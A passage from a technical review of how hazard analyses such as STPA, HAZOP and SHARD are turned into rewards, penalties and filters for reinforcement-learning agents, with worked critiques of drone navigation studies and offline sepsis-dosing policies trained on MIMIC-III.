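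PS2-RL's safety comes from the layer, not from what the network has learned. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from a trained quadrotor agent, it exceeded the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes, by about half a metre on average. When they added the layer to an agent trained without it, every episode was safe. Training with the layer in place reduced the tracking errors by a further 41% to 45%.

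The guarantee requires an accurate, deterministic model of how the system moves and a starting point from which the backup policy can recover. Yun and colleagues had both, and they set the lane width and ceiling themselves instead of deriving them from a hazard analysis. For the lift door, the layer would also need to predict what a passenger will do next.

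## What did STPA change in the training of a delivery drone?

Yun and colleagues chose their quadrotor's ceiling themselves, but Senczyszyn and colleagues took the safety limit for the simulated drone in RL-STPA from a hazard analysis. They then tested the drone and retrained it. Unfortunately, the paper leaves out the most useful result, which is how the retrained drone performed. The only figure for that comes from a set of slides.

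### Subtasks and unsafe control actions

A single neural network has to navigate the drone to a target and land it, avoiding obstacles on the way. STPA examines control actions, but the network has no separate command for "avoid the tree". Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore split the mission into three subtasks, based partly on the phases of the flight and partly on expert judgment, and treat each subtask as a control action that the agent can provide, withhold or mistime. Their results concern the second subtask, obstacle avoidance.

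The key safety constraint is a minimum separation of 0.25 metres between the drone and any obstacle. For obstacle avoidance, the analysis lists one UCA of each type:

- UCA-1: the agent doesn't avoid an obstacle that it is approaching.
- UCA-2: the agent takes avoiding action when there is no obstacle.
- UCA-3: the agent avoids the obstacle too late to do so safely.
- UCA-4: the agent doesn't avoid the obstacle strongly enough to keep a safe distance.

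UCA-2 leads to one hazard, and the other three UCAs lead to a different one. UCA-4 is in the row for actions that stop too soon or last too long, although it describes an action's strength rather than its duration. When Senczyszyn and colleagues later examined the flights in wind, they found that some avoiding actions were too weak and others were too strong. The second problem was an unsafe action that the analysts hadn't listed.

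### Testing the trained drone

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the agent for 20 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In each test flight, the drone started at a fixed distance from an obstacle and had to reach a point the same distance away on the other side. They repeated the test with more wind or a different obstacle.

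| Condition | Success rate | Flights out of 20 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% | 20 | 84–100% |
| One tree, 2.25 m/s | 100% | 20 | 84–100% |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 95% | 19 | 76–99% |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 55% | 11 | 34–74% |
| One tree, 18 m/s | 40% | 8 | 22–61% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% | 18 | 70–97% |

The last column is a Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown success rate. It assumes 20 flights in every row, which the paper confirms for one tree without wind, one tree at 9 m/s, and three trees. The drop between 4.5 and 9 m/s is too large to plausibly be bad luck. The other differences between neighbouring conditions are less certain, because only three flights separate 9 m/s from 18 m/s and two separate one tree from three.

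Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in training. Restricting where a system may operate is a legitimate use of a hazard analysis, and it needs no retraining. But the drone failed one of its 20 flights at 4.5 m/s. They also report that it came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree in calm air, which broke the safety constraint.

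The number of flights is also small for a deployment decision. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) propose calculating the probability that a controller's true success rate exceeds a required level, then using it to decide whether to approve the controller, reject it or continue testing. Suppose the required rate is 95% and, before testing, every possible rate is equally likely. Ten successes in ten flights give a 43% probability that the controller is good enough, and 20 in 20 give 66%. The drone's 19 in 20 gives only 28%. After 200 successes in 200 flights, the probability is above 99.99%. Extra flights are usually easy to run in simulation. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, measures a drone's success over 1,000 runs, enough to estimate a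 95% success rate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), describes the larger procedure that the drone tests fit into. Its seven steps are requirements, the simulator and algorithm, the reward and safety requirements, training, evaluation, approval, and use. Engineers repeat the process for each candidate algorithm, and experience in use leads to new requirements. Besides wind and obstacles, the slides list noisy sensors, noisy actions, delayed inputs and missing information as disturbances to test.

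These disturbances can also occur together. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to drone landing and found that combined disturbances raised failure rates by up to 60% when training had not prepared the agent for them. Testing wind and obstacles one at a time, as in the table, could miss such effects.

### The separation penalty

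The tests led to two changes in training: a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, and extra training stages with wind. The paper doesn't give a formula for the new penalty. It does give one for a score that Senczyszyn and colleagues used to evaluate the obstacle-avoidance subtask:

$$\text{Penalty} = -5\cdot\frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is the minimum separation and $d_{\text{lidar}}$ is the distance to the obstacle as measured by the drone's laser scanner. A designer might easily copy this formula into a reward function, which would be a mistake. With a threshold of 0.25 metres, it gives these values:

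| Distance to the obstacle | Formula as published | Cut off at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | −3 | −3 |
| 0.25 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 m | +5 | 0 |
| 1.00 m | +15 | 0 |

Beyond the threshold, the penalty becomes a bonus that grows with distance. A drone that hovered for ever a metre from a tree would collect 15 points per step, or 1,500 points in total at the paper's discount factor of 0.99, and might never deliver anything. The drone would also earn more by swerving away from obstacles that were no threat to it, which is close to UCA-2.

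The repair is to cut the term off at zero, as Qian and Mitsch did with their margins:

$$r_{\text{sep}} = -5\cdot\max\left(0,\;\frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}\right)$$

Even the repaired penalty only partly reflects the UCAs. It depends on the drone's distance from the obstacle, not on its action, so it covers UCA-1, UCA-3 and UCA-4 with a single term and leaves out UCA-2. It also starts only in the last 0.25 metres, which a drone at 3 m/s crosses in less than a tenth of a second, probably too little time to turn. The agent can still learn to turn earlier, because training takes later penalties into account, but the term doesn't specify how early.

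Using two distances is one way to give an earlier signal. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot incurs a cost when it crosses a "danger" threshold, and the episode ends only at a stricter collision threshold. For the drone, the designer could keep 0.25 metres as the limit and start the penalty further out. The designer would choose the wider margin, and the hazard analysis would still supply the limit.

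### From 55% to 95%

For the second change, Senczyszyn and colleagues added a curriculum after the initial training, with 3 million steps at each wind level. In the paper, they left the results for future work, citing lack of space. According to the September 2025 slides, introducing wind into the curriculum raised the success rate from 55% to 95%.

If both figures rest on 20 flights, the drone went from 11 successes to 19. The 95% intervals are 34–74% before, 76–99% after, and about 13 to 61 percentage points for the improvement. If the two agents were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time, so the retrained agent was very probably better in wind. This calculation covers only chance variation in the test flights. Training again with a different random seed might produce a better or worse agent, and the slides report only one figure before and one after.

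It's also unclear which wind speed the figures refer to. The slides label the 55% result "heavy wind", but the paper reports 55% for medium wind (9 m/s) and 40% for heavy wind (18 m/s). Most likely, both slide figures are for 9 m/s.

The slides attribute the improvement to the wind training, but they also list an improved reward function among the countermeasures. It is unclear whether the agent that reached 95% was trained with the new separation penalty. If it was, some of the improvement may have come from the penalty. The slides also don't report how close the retrained drone flew to obstacles, which the penalty was supposed to change.

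The two accounts also disagree about the original drone, which maintained the minimum separation in calm air according to the slides but violated it according to the paper. If the paper is right, the original reward failed to keep the drone far enough away even in calm air, and a penalty is an obvious response. If the slides are right, the drone kept its distance until something disturbed it, and training in wind might have been enough.

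Training time is another possible explanation. Four wind levels at 3 million steps each would add 12 million steps to the original 20 million. A fair comparison would train four agents for equally long: one with neither change, one with the penalty, one with the wind, and one with both. Each would need several random seeds and a few hundred test flights, with both success and separation recorded. The test flights should also include winds the agents haven't trained in, such as gusts. Otherwise, a good result may only show that an agent has learned to handle the wind speeds in its curriculum.

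A comparison with mixed training would also be useful, because exposure to wind may matter more than the order, and the published figures don't distinguish the two. Other evidence for ordered training is encouraging but doesn't involve hazard analysis. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight* compared a curriculum, training guided by optimal trajectories, and a combination of the two. The combination had the highest stable success rate and the shortest flight times, while training with the curriculum alone was slower because it relied on exploration. Davies and Sagoo (2025), in *Towards Verification of Learning-Based UAS Trajectory Generation in Uncertain Environments*, propose increasing the difficulty gradually to make the resulting policy easier to verify.

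A high success rate can also hide near misses. In *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025), a curriculum-trained drone reached its target in all 30 tests, but in five of them it started too fast or facing the wrong way and came close to the ground before recovering.

### Wind training and a wind penalty

A more recent drone study comes closer to separating the effects of the reward and the wind. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WAND*, trained a quadrotor to fly through dense obstacles in simulated winds of up to 15 m/s. Their safety term doesn't come from a hazard analysis, but it addresses the same problem as UCA-4. A small network estimates how strongly the wind is pushing the drone, and the reward then demands more room on the side it is being pushed towards:

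$$r_{\text{wind}} = -\Big[a\cdot\max\big(0,\;0.3\,a + 0.5 - d\big)\Big]^2$$

Here $a$ is the estimated acceleration from the wind and $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction. In a weak wind that accelerates the drone at 1 m/s², the penalty applies only within 0.8 metres of the obstacle. At 3 m/s², it applies within 1.4 metres.

The wind-trained agents all practiced in randomly chosen winds, with no planned order from weak to strong. The agent with only this training still generally succeeded less often as the wind grew stronger. A second agent's controller also used the wind estimate to counteract the wind, which helped. The full system added the wind estimate to the policy's inputs and the wind penalty to the reward.

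Tang and colleagues also tested these additions separately, with five random seeds per version. Giving the policy the wind estimate without the penalty did not markedly improve on the second agent. Adding the penalty didn't help much either when the part of the network that processes the estimate started with random weights. Performance clearly improved when the reward included the penalty and that part started at zero, so that it had no effect at first. This is good evidence that a hazard penalty can add to the benefit of wind training, but also that its effect may depend on network details that a safety analyst is unlikely to specify.

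Across 12 windy test settings with 50 flights each, the full system's success rate was on average 8.3 percentage points higher than the second agent's. In one fixed layout with a 7.5 m/s crosswind, the full system succeeded in all 40 flights, 20 in each wind direction. The second agent succeeded in 12 of 20 with the wind from one side and crashed in all 20 with the wind from the other. In real indoor flights with fans, the full system succeeded in 18 of 20 and the second agent in 13 of 20, a difference that could be due to chance.

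### Other robots

In *Decision Making with STPA through Markov Decision Process*, Zacharaki, Kostavelis and Dokas (2021) turned a larger STPA into a reward for a robot arm that shares a workspace with a person. Their analysis produced 34 unsafe control actions, six safe ones and two recovery actions, such as warning the operator. They classified the system's states as unsafe, recovery or safe. The reward is positive when an action moves the system from an unsafe state to a safe one, and negative when it moves the system from a safe or recovery state to an unsafe one.

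Grouping the states avoids setting 34 separate penalties but loses most of the detail. The hazards range from the robot exceeding its speed limit near a person to an object slipping from its grip, and a reward based only on the three groups treats them alike. The actions the program can select also include failures that no controller would choose, such as a communication dropout or a broken sensor.

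Zacharaki and colleagues wrote down the probabilities of the system's transitions and observations and used a planning program to calculate the policy, instead of training an agent. Many of these probabilities were assumptions, such as the 1 in 8 assigned to each of the eight observations linked to task planning. In 100 simulated runs, the policy completed the task 60 times. The other 40 runs ended in loss scenarios, 15 of which repeated earlier ones. The runs show that the model can generate plausible loss scenarios, but without a comparison policy, they don't show whether the STPA reward made the robot safer.

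*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) started from a HAZOP and trained a simulated delivery vehicle to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones. The HAZOP found that a total of about 20 time steps in these zones during a mission could put the goods at substantial risk. The reward turned this finding into a penalty of 0.1 for each step in a zone, and it also included a penalty of 10 for a collision.

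The reward leaves out the 20-step limit. The agent loses 0.1 for every step in a zone, whether it is the first or the 21st, so it loses as many points for 100 steps there as for one collision. The printed formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so a collision would earn the agent 10 points, but the low collision rate suggests that the code had the right sign. The trained vehicle then went through two sets of tests.

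| | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three targets from random starts but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle. The result from random starts is weaker than it looks, because the vehicle was required to stay no longer than 20 steps and the reported 15.5 is an average, so many missions could still have gone over. Imrie and colleagues recommend revising the training and test plans, but they don't report a retrained vehicle.

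Engineers may not want to rely on training alone. In slides on STPA for drone flight tests, Thomas (2024) lists several safeguards, including training agents in simulation to stay within limits, having an agent disable itself if it exceeds a limit, and letting a remote pilot disable it at any time. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, proposes using STPA to design a separate safety supervisor that would monitor mobile robots at Amazon while they work. That framework is still in development.

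## What did hazard penalties change in a sepsis treatment policy?

Researchers can't rerun a patient's treatment the way they can rerun a simulated drone flight. They therefore train a drug-dosing agent on records of what doctors did, and mostly have to evaluate it on such records too. Two studies with overlapping authors added hazard penalties to such an agent and counted its dangerous recommendations before and after.

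In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall so far that the organs fail. Doctors raise blood pressure with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors* (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), but they don't agree on the best doses.

Both studies use MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from the United States. Work on these data usually divides a patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step the agent receives nearly 50 measurements, such as blood pressure and test results, and picks one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, for 25 possible actions. The reward depends mainly on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The agent learns from the records and never treats anybody during training, which is called *offline* reinforcement learning. Most later reinforcement learning work on sepsis builds on the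 AI Clinician, a system that a group at Imperial College London published in 2018.

### The sudden dose change

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, adapted a published agent and checked it for sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Clinicians change these doses gradually because the body clears half a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes. A sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can push it dangerously high or disturb the heart's rhythm.

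Jia, Lawton and colleagues published the formal analysis behind this concern a year later, in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021). Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers drew up a workflow in which a doctor chooses a dose, sees the agent's recommendation and then makes the final decision. They examined it with SHARD, a method related to HAZOP that applies guide words to flows of information. For vasopressors they found six hazards: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, a wrong dose, a sudden change between two doses, and a delay. They skipped the guide word "early" because clinical researchers are still debating whether earlier treatment is better.

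The table for sudden dose changes lists 19 possible causes. A reward cannot address most of them, such as a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error, or a doctor who trusts the machine too much. Five concern the agent's input features, its reward, the cost function used in training, the training settings and the data. The team turned these five into requirements that support a main requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice".

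That requirement contains no number. The threshold came from the dose levels the agent can choose. Each level covers a range of doses, which Jia and colleagues represent by its median.

| Vasopressor level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median dose (µg/kg/min) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.135 | 0.27 | 0.786 |
| Change if the next dose is level 4 | 0.786 | 0.746 | 0.651 | 0.516 | 0 |

The study counted a change in dose as dangerous only above 0.75, so only a move between no drug and the highest level qualifies. A policy that gives 0.04 at one step and 0.786 at the next makes a change of 0.746, which isn't counted, though a patient would hardly notice the difference between that and a change just over the threshold. The four-hour steps also hide gradual changes, so a clinician who raises the dose every ten minutes for three hours may appear in the data to have made a single jump.

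Jia and colleagues then took the largest one-step change for each of 2,160 test patients.

| | Patients with the largest jump | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 170 (7.87%) | 24% | 8.07 |

(The 2021 paper reports 60 patients for the clinicians instead of 57.) The modification removed 77.5% of the cases. Some of that reduction could come from recommending vasopressors less often, which leaves fewer chances for the dose to jump. But vasopressor use fell by only 37%, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

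In the 2021 paper, Jia and colleagues conclude that the modified policy meets the main requirement, though its rate is still three times the clinicians'. Whether that is "close" is a matter of judgment, because the requirement had no limit in it when it reached the training code.

### Two changes at once

To produce the modified policy, Jia and colleagues gave the agent an extra input, the change in vasopressor dose since the previous step. As with the late door command, an agent needs some record of the past to recognise this kind of hazard. The researchers also added a term to the *training loss*, the quantity that training adjusts the network to reduce, but did not change the reward.

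The network estimates a value $Q(s,a;\theta)$ for each of the 25 actions, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, and the policy recommends the action with the highest estimate. The altered loss is

$$L(\theta) = E\big[(Q_{\text{target}} - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big] + \lambda_1\max(|Q(s,a;\theta)| - 20,\,0) + \lambda_2\max(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\,0)$$

The first term makes the estimates agree with the rewards in the records, the second discourages extreme estimates, and the third is the hazard penalty. $V_{\text{change}}$ is the recommended dose minus the dose at the previous step.

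As printed, the third term has no effect on what the network learns. Training adjusts each weight according to how the loss would change if that weight moved very slightly. Suppose the patient is on no vasopressor, and the network estimates the value of the highest dose at 8.0 and a middle dose at 7.6. The policy recommends the highest dose, and the penalty is $\lambda_2(0.786 - 0.75) = 0.036\lambda_2$. If the weights move a little and the estimates become 7.9 and 7.7, the policy still recommends the highest dose and the penalty doesn't change. It drops to zero only when the middle dose's estimate overtakes the highest dose's. Everywhere else the penalty's slope is zero, so gradient descent doesn't adjust the weights to reduce it.

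The program may differ from the formula. Jia and colleagues write that the term penalises the network's output values, which the formula doesn't do. They have published their code, so a reader could check. The term could also have had an indirect effect if they used the loss to choose between training settings.

If the term did nothing, the improvement must come from the extra input or from ordinary variation between training runs. The reward would not penalize jumps, but the input could still have helped. In the records, jumps probably happen mostly to patients who are already collapsing, many of whom die, so a network given the jump as an input may learn to predict a bad outcome after it. It would then avoid jumps because of who received them. The 2021 paper also lists "fluids and vasopressors received" among the original agent's inputs, so it is less clear how much the new one added.

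Neither paper tests the two changes separately, so there is no way to apportion the 77.5%.

A designer who wants the penalty to work has several options. One is to replace the recommended dose in the formula with an average over all the doses, weighted by how highly the network rates each:

$$\bar V = \sum_a p_a V_a, \qquad p_a = \frac{e^{Q(s,a;\theta)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b;\theta)/T}}$$

Here $V_a$ is the vasopressor dose in action $a$, and $T$ controls how strongly the average favours the top-rated action. This version of the penalty has a gradient, so training can reduce it. A second option is to put the penalty in the reward, which feeds into $Q_{\text{target}}$. But the records contain few jumps, so the network would have to estimate the values of jumps that aren't in them. A third option is to enforce the rule without training. The rule depends only on the last dose and the proposed one,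 so a program can remove the forbidden dose levels before the policy chooses. That would reduce the number of forbidden jumps to zero, if the program compares each proposed dose with the one the patient is actually receiving.

### Four scenarios at 30 points each

Penalising sudden changes does not address five of the six hazards in the SHARD analysis, including the first, "No vasopressor administered". *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) covered both too little and too much treatment, and its agent was the AI Clinician itself.

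They followed AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It combines templates for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with a process for producing the evidence. Its six stages are safety scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment, and engineers return to an earlier stage when they find a problem at a later one.

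AMLAS assumes supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues applied a version adapted for reinforcement learning to their delivery vehicle. They explain that the data stage can't supply a fixed dataset, so it produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, and an independent team produces the verification plan. Safety requirements usually have to describe sequences of steps, because it may be impossible to tell whether a single action in a single state is safe. Imrie and colleagues also advise developers to assume that the reward gives little information about the agent's overall behaviour.

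Festor and colleagues worked three years before this adaptation and left out data management and deployment testing. They drew their hazards from clinicians' opinions and the medical literature, not from a table of guide words, although the result looks much like a HAZOP that applies "less" and "more" to two drugs. The University of York blog post *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), by two of the researchers, traces the idea to Jia's observation that no hard rule stopped the agent from making obviously dangerous decisions.

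| Scenario | Context | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor level | 2,986 of 118,869 (3%) |
| C | Blood pressure and central venous pressure both low | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid level | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

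(Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure in mmHg. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to whether the patient has enough fluid.)

Each row has the form of an unsafe control action and translates directly into a predicate. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision satisfied one of the four predicates. They found by trial and error that 30 was "necessary and sufficient" to alter the policy. All four scenarios carry the same penalty, whatever their severity.

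| | Unsafe decisions | Against clinicians | Against the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | −7% | |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | −12% | −6% |

More than half of the 12% difference that the paper emphasises was there before penalties were added, because the original policy was already safer than the clinicians by this measure. The penalties removed 1,150 of the original policy's 20,079 unsafe decisions, or about 6%. The retrained policy did better than the original in three scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth.

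Festor and colleagues describe the 984,269 decisions behind the count as the training dataset, so the table doesn't show how the retrained policy would behave with new patients. The clinicians' four scenario counts also add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may fall under two scenarios, or a digit may be mistyped. With the larger total, the reduction relative to clinicians would be 16%, and the 6% figure wouldn't change.

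The penalty of 30 points may have done so little because of how the AI Clinician represents patients, though the paper doesn't discuss this. The AI Clinician sorts patients into several hundred clusters and recommends one action per cluster. The predicate for scenario A tests whether blood pressure is below 55, but the agent observes only the patient's cluster. If one in ten patients in a cluster has a pressure that low, leaving the cluster untreated incurs an average penalty of 3 points instead of 30, and that patient goes untreated with the other nine. A large enough penalty would get that patient treated, but also the other nine, who may not need it. A finer description of blood pressure would probably help more.

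Festor's retrained policy recommended more low-dose vasopressor, presumably to deal with the untreated patients in scenarios A and C, while Jia's modified policy cut vasopressor use from 38% of the time to 24%. The two rules are compatible, because a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed can start on a low or middle dose. But neither study measured the other's hazard, so Jia's policy may leave more patients with low blood pressure untreated, and Festor's may still make sudden jumps in dose.

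### Scoring a policy that has treated nobody

Both studies also report lower expected results for the safer policy. In Jia's table, the estimated value falls from 10.9 to 8.07, which removes three-quarters of the original policy's advantage over the clinicians. In Festor's study, the median falls from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians score 0.

Jia and colleagues changed the loss, not the reward, so their three values at least measure the same thing. Festor and colleagues changed the reward, and they warn that this alone would lower the estimate. Suppose the retrained policy kept patients alive as often as before but entered one of the four scenarios about once for every three patients. At 30 points each, the penalties would lower the estimate by roughly 10 points per patient, which would explain the whole fall. It's equally possible that the policy rarely incurs a penalty and that survival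 got worse. Scoring both policies with the original reward and reporting the violations separately would show which explanation is right.

How anyone can put a value on an untried policy is a harder question. A common method is *weighted importance sampling*. It keeps the real patients and their real outcomes, but gives more weight to those whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done:

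$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$G_i$ is the total reward for patient $i$, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' behaviour. If the new policy always picks a single action, a patient's weight becomes zero the first time the clinician takes a different one. With 18 steps over 72 hours and 70% agreement at each step, only about one patient in 600 would have a nonzero weight, or three or four patients in a test set of 2,160.

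Jia and colleagues instead fitted a model of how patients respond to treatment and used it to calculate each policy's value. This method uses all the data, but the model has to extrapolate wherever a policy does what doctors rarely did. The original policy jumped in 35% of patients, compared with 2.6% for the clinicians, so much of its estimated value of 10.9 may rest on extrapolation. The safer policy could therefore give up less value than it appears to.

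They also plotted patients' mortality against the gap between the doctor's dose and the policy's. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, which they take as a sign that the policy is valid. The original policy passed the same test despite its jumps. Patients who need no vasopressor tend to survive, and both the doctor and the policy tend to give them none, so their gap is often zero.

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024), a later study of the same database, shows how widely these methods can disagree. It scored ten policies, some of them deliberately absurd. The paper's own policy came first under weighted importance sampling but last under the doubly robust method, which combines importance weights with a fitted model. A policy of giving everyone the maximum dose of everything came second under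 the doubly robust method.

Festor's 99.5 also looks too high. The figures suggest a scale on which survival earns 100 points and death loses 100. If so, and ignoring discounting, 99.5 means that nearly every patient lives. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, calculated exact limits for ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that models about 17,000 patients from MIMIC-III with the same kind of clusters. Survival in that model must fall between 63.3% and 87.5% under any policy. On that scale, the limits are about 27 and 75, so both the AI Clinician's 99.5 and the clinicians' 0 fall outside them. The two models aren't identical, but these limits are a reason not to put much weight on the difference between 99.5 and 90.

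### What the labels leave out

The count of unsafe decisions is the firmer result because it needs no such estimate, but it does depend on whether the decisions labelled unsafe really were. Doctors left more than half of their patients with very low blood pressure untreated, so either their care was alarmingly bad or the "unsafe" label misses something.

Festor and colleagues trained a second model to predict which patients would receive an "unsafe" decision. In scenario A, they tended to be less sick, with lower organ-failure scores and lower lactate (high lactate is a warning sign in sepsis). Doctors may have judged that these patients could tolerate a low reading. Other patients were dying, and their doctors had stopped treating them aggressively. The researchers tried to exclude such cases but expect that some remain. In scenario B, a patient with bleeding around the brain may need abnormally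 high pressure to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries.

In each of these cases the penalty is wrong, but the agent can't detect this because its inputs don't include the reason for the decision. It learns to expect a 30-point penalty for sparing a dying patient further treatment. The thresholds are uncertain too. Festor and colleagues note that medicine has no agreed cut-off for low blood pressure, and they call central venous pressure a poor proxy for fluid volume. The penalties changed only 1,150 decisions in total, about 7% of the number clinicians made in scenario A alone, so a small number of mislabelled cases could cast doubt on the effect.

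Watching doctors use the system might settle this, but more data of the same kind won't. The University of York post describes plans to install the agent in a realistic intensive-care simulation suite and study when doctors trust its advice. The workflow in the 2021 paper would suit such a test because the doctor commits to a dose before seeing the agent's, so any change of mind is visible.

### Cost limits and action filters

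Later studies on MIMIC-III have mostly moved from penalties to cost limits. Few of them start from a hazard analysis.

Fang and colleagues also studied sudden dose changes. In their data, 2.45% of physicians' vasopressor decisions changed the dose by more than 0.75, compared with 21% for an agent with no constraint. (Jia counted patients rather than decisions.) They first hand-wrote a cost function that added one unit for giving more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours and one for a vasopressor dose above 1 µg/kg/min. This eliminated large changes, but only because the agent almost stopped giving vasopressors, with a highest dose of 0.0011.

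The cost signal covered overdoses but not withheld treatment, so an agent that never treats is perfectly safe by that measure. The platform screen door analysts avoided this problem by counting a door that stays shut as a hazard. Fang and colleagues also had GPT-4 write a cost function, which added a penalty for sudden dose changes. As printed, the penalty applies only to increases, although a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse.

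Fang and colleagues prefer a learned cost function. A network learns to assign low cost to what physicians did and high cost to treatment sequences that a model generated with unrealistically high rewards as the target. The resulting agent also made no large changes, and its highest dose was 0.11. Fang and colleagues say this isn't overly conservative, but they give the typical range as 0.1 to 0.2, so the sickest patient in the data would receive about the least that doctors normally give.

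They also report that the policy's doses match those given to surviving patients unusually well. To measure this, they take equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, rank them by how close the doctor's dose was to the policy's, and calculate the percentage of the closer half who survived. Guessing would give 50%. For vasopressors, the policy with the learned cost scored 65%, but the agent that gave almost none scored 60%, presumably because survivors needed less of the drug.

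Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, set limits on the patient's condition instead of the dose. Oxygen saturation should stay at or above 92%, and urine output at or above 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. They also added a "guardian", which limits how often the policy leads to situations unlike any in the records. Unlike Jia and colleagues, they tested the patient limits and the guardian separately, with five random seeds for each version.

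| | Estimated mortality | Vasopressor change score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No estimate | 48.1 |
| Safety limits only | No estimate | 50.5 |
| Guardian only | 2.32% | 1.24 |
| Both | 1.38% | 4.34 |
| Clinicians | 6.32% | 4.34 |

A higher change score means larger swings in dose. Without the guardian, the swings were more than ten times as large as the clinicians', and the safety limits did not reduce them. Limiting oxygen and urine evidently doesn't prevent sudden dose changes, so a designer who cares about both hazards has to specify a limit for each. The guardian reduced the swings without an explicit limit on dose changes, by keeping the agent close to what doctors do. Adding the safety limits then lowered the estimated mortality further. The mortality estimates come from a model learned from the records, and 1.38% is hard to believe because Gross finds that at least 12.5% of patients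 die under any policy in ICU-Sepsis, though the patients and the definition of death may differ.

Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained an agent on ICU-Sepsis, using a Lagrangian method to limit violations of four constraints from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. The agent broke a constraint in 22.88% of cases, the lowest rate of any method they trained. Adding a filter that checks each action before the patient would receive it cut the rate to 0.41%. (They call this a 97.2% reduction, but the two figures give 98.2%.) As with the quadrotor's safety layer, most of the safety came from the filter rather than the agent's training.

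The filter changed about 21% of the agent's decisions. Without the filter, the trained agent's survival rate was 78.4%, a little over halfway between the rates for Gross's worst and best possible policies. Changing that many decisions could raise or lower survival.

Gross also trained an agent on the benchmark, with a filter that replaced any action that wasn't optimal for survival. The agent reached the maximum of 87.5%. Gross found that in 93.4% of states it relied mainly on the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, so it may mostly be continuing what the last doctor did. This matters for Jia's extra input, which also describes recent dosing, because an agent that repeats the previous dose makes no sudden changes. It would do well on the count of jumps even if its doses didn't depend on the patient's condition.

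## Do driving rewards reflect hazard analysis?

The many published rewards for self-driving cars show little sign of hazard analysis, even though carmakers have international standards for deciding which hazards to look for and how to rate them. The sepsis researchers had to decide both for themselves.

### The ratings in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

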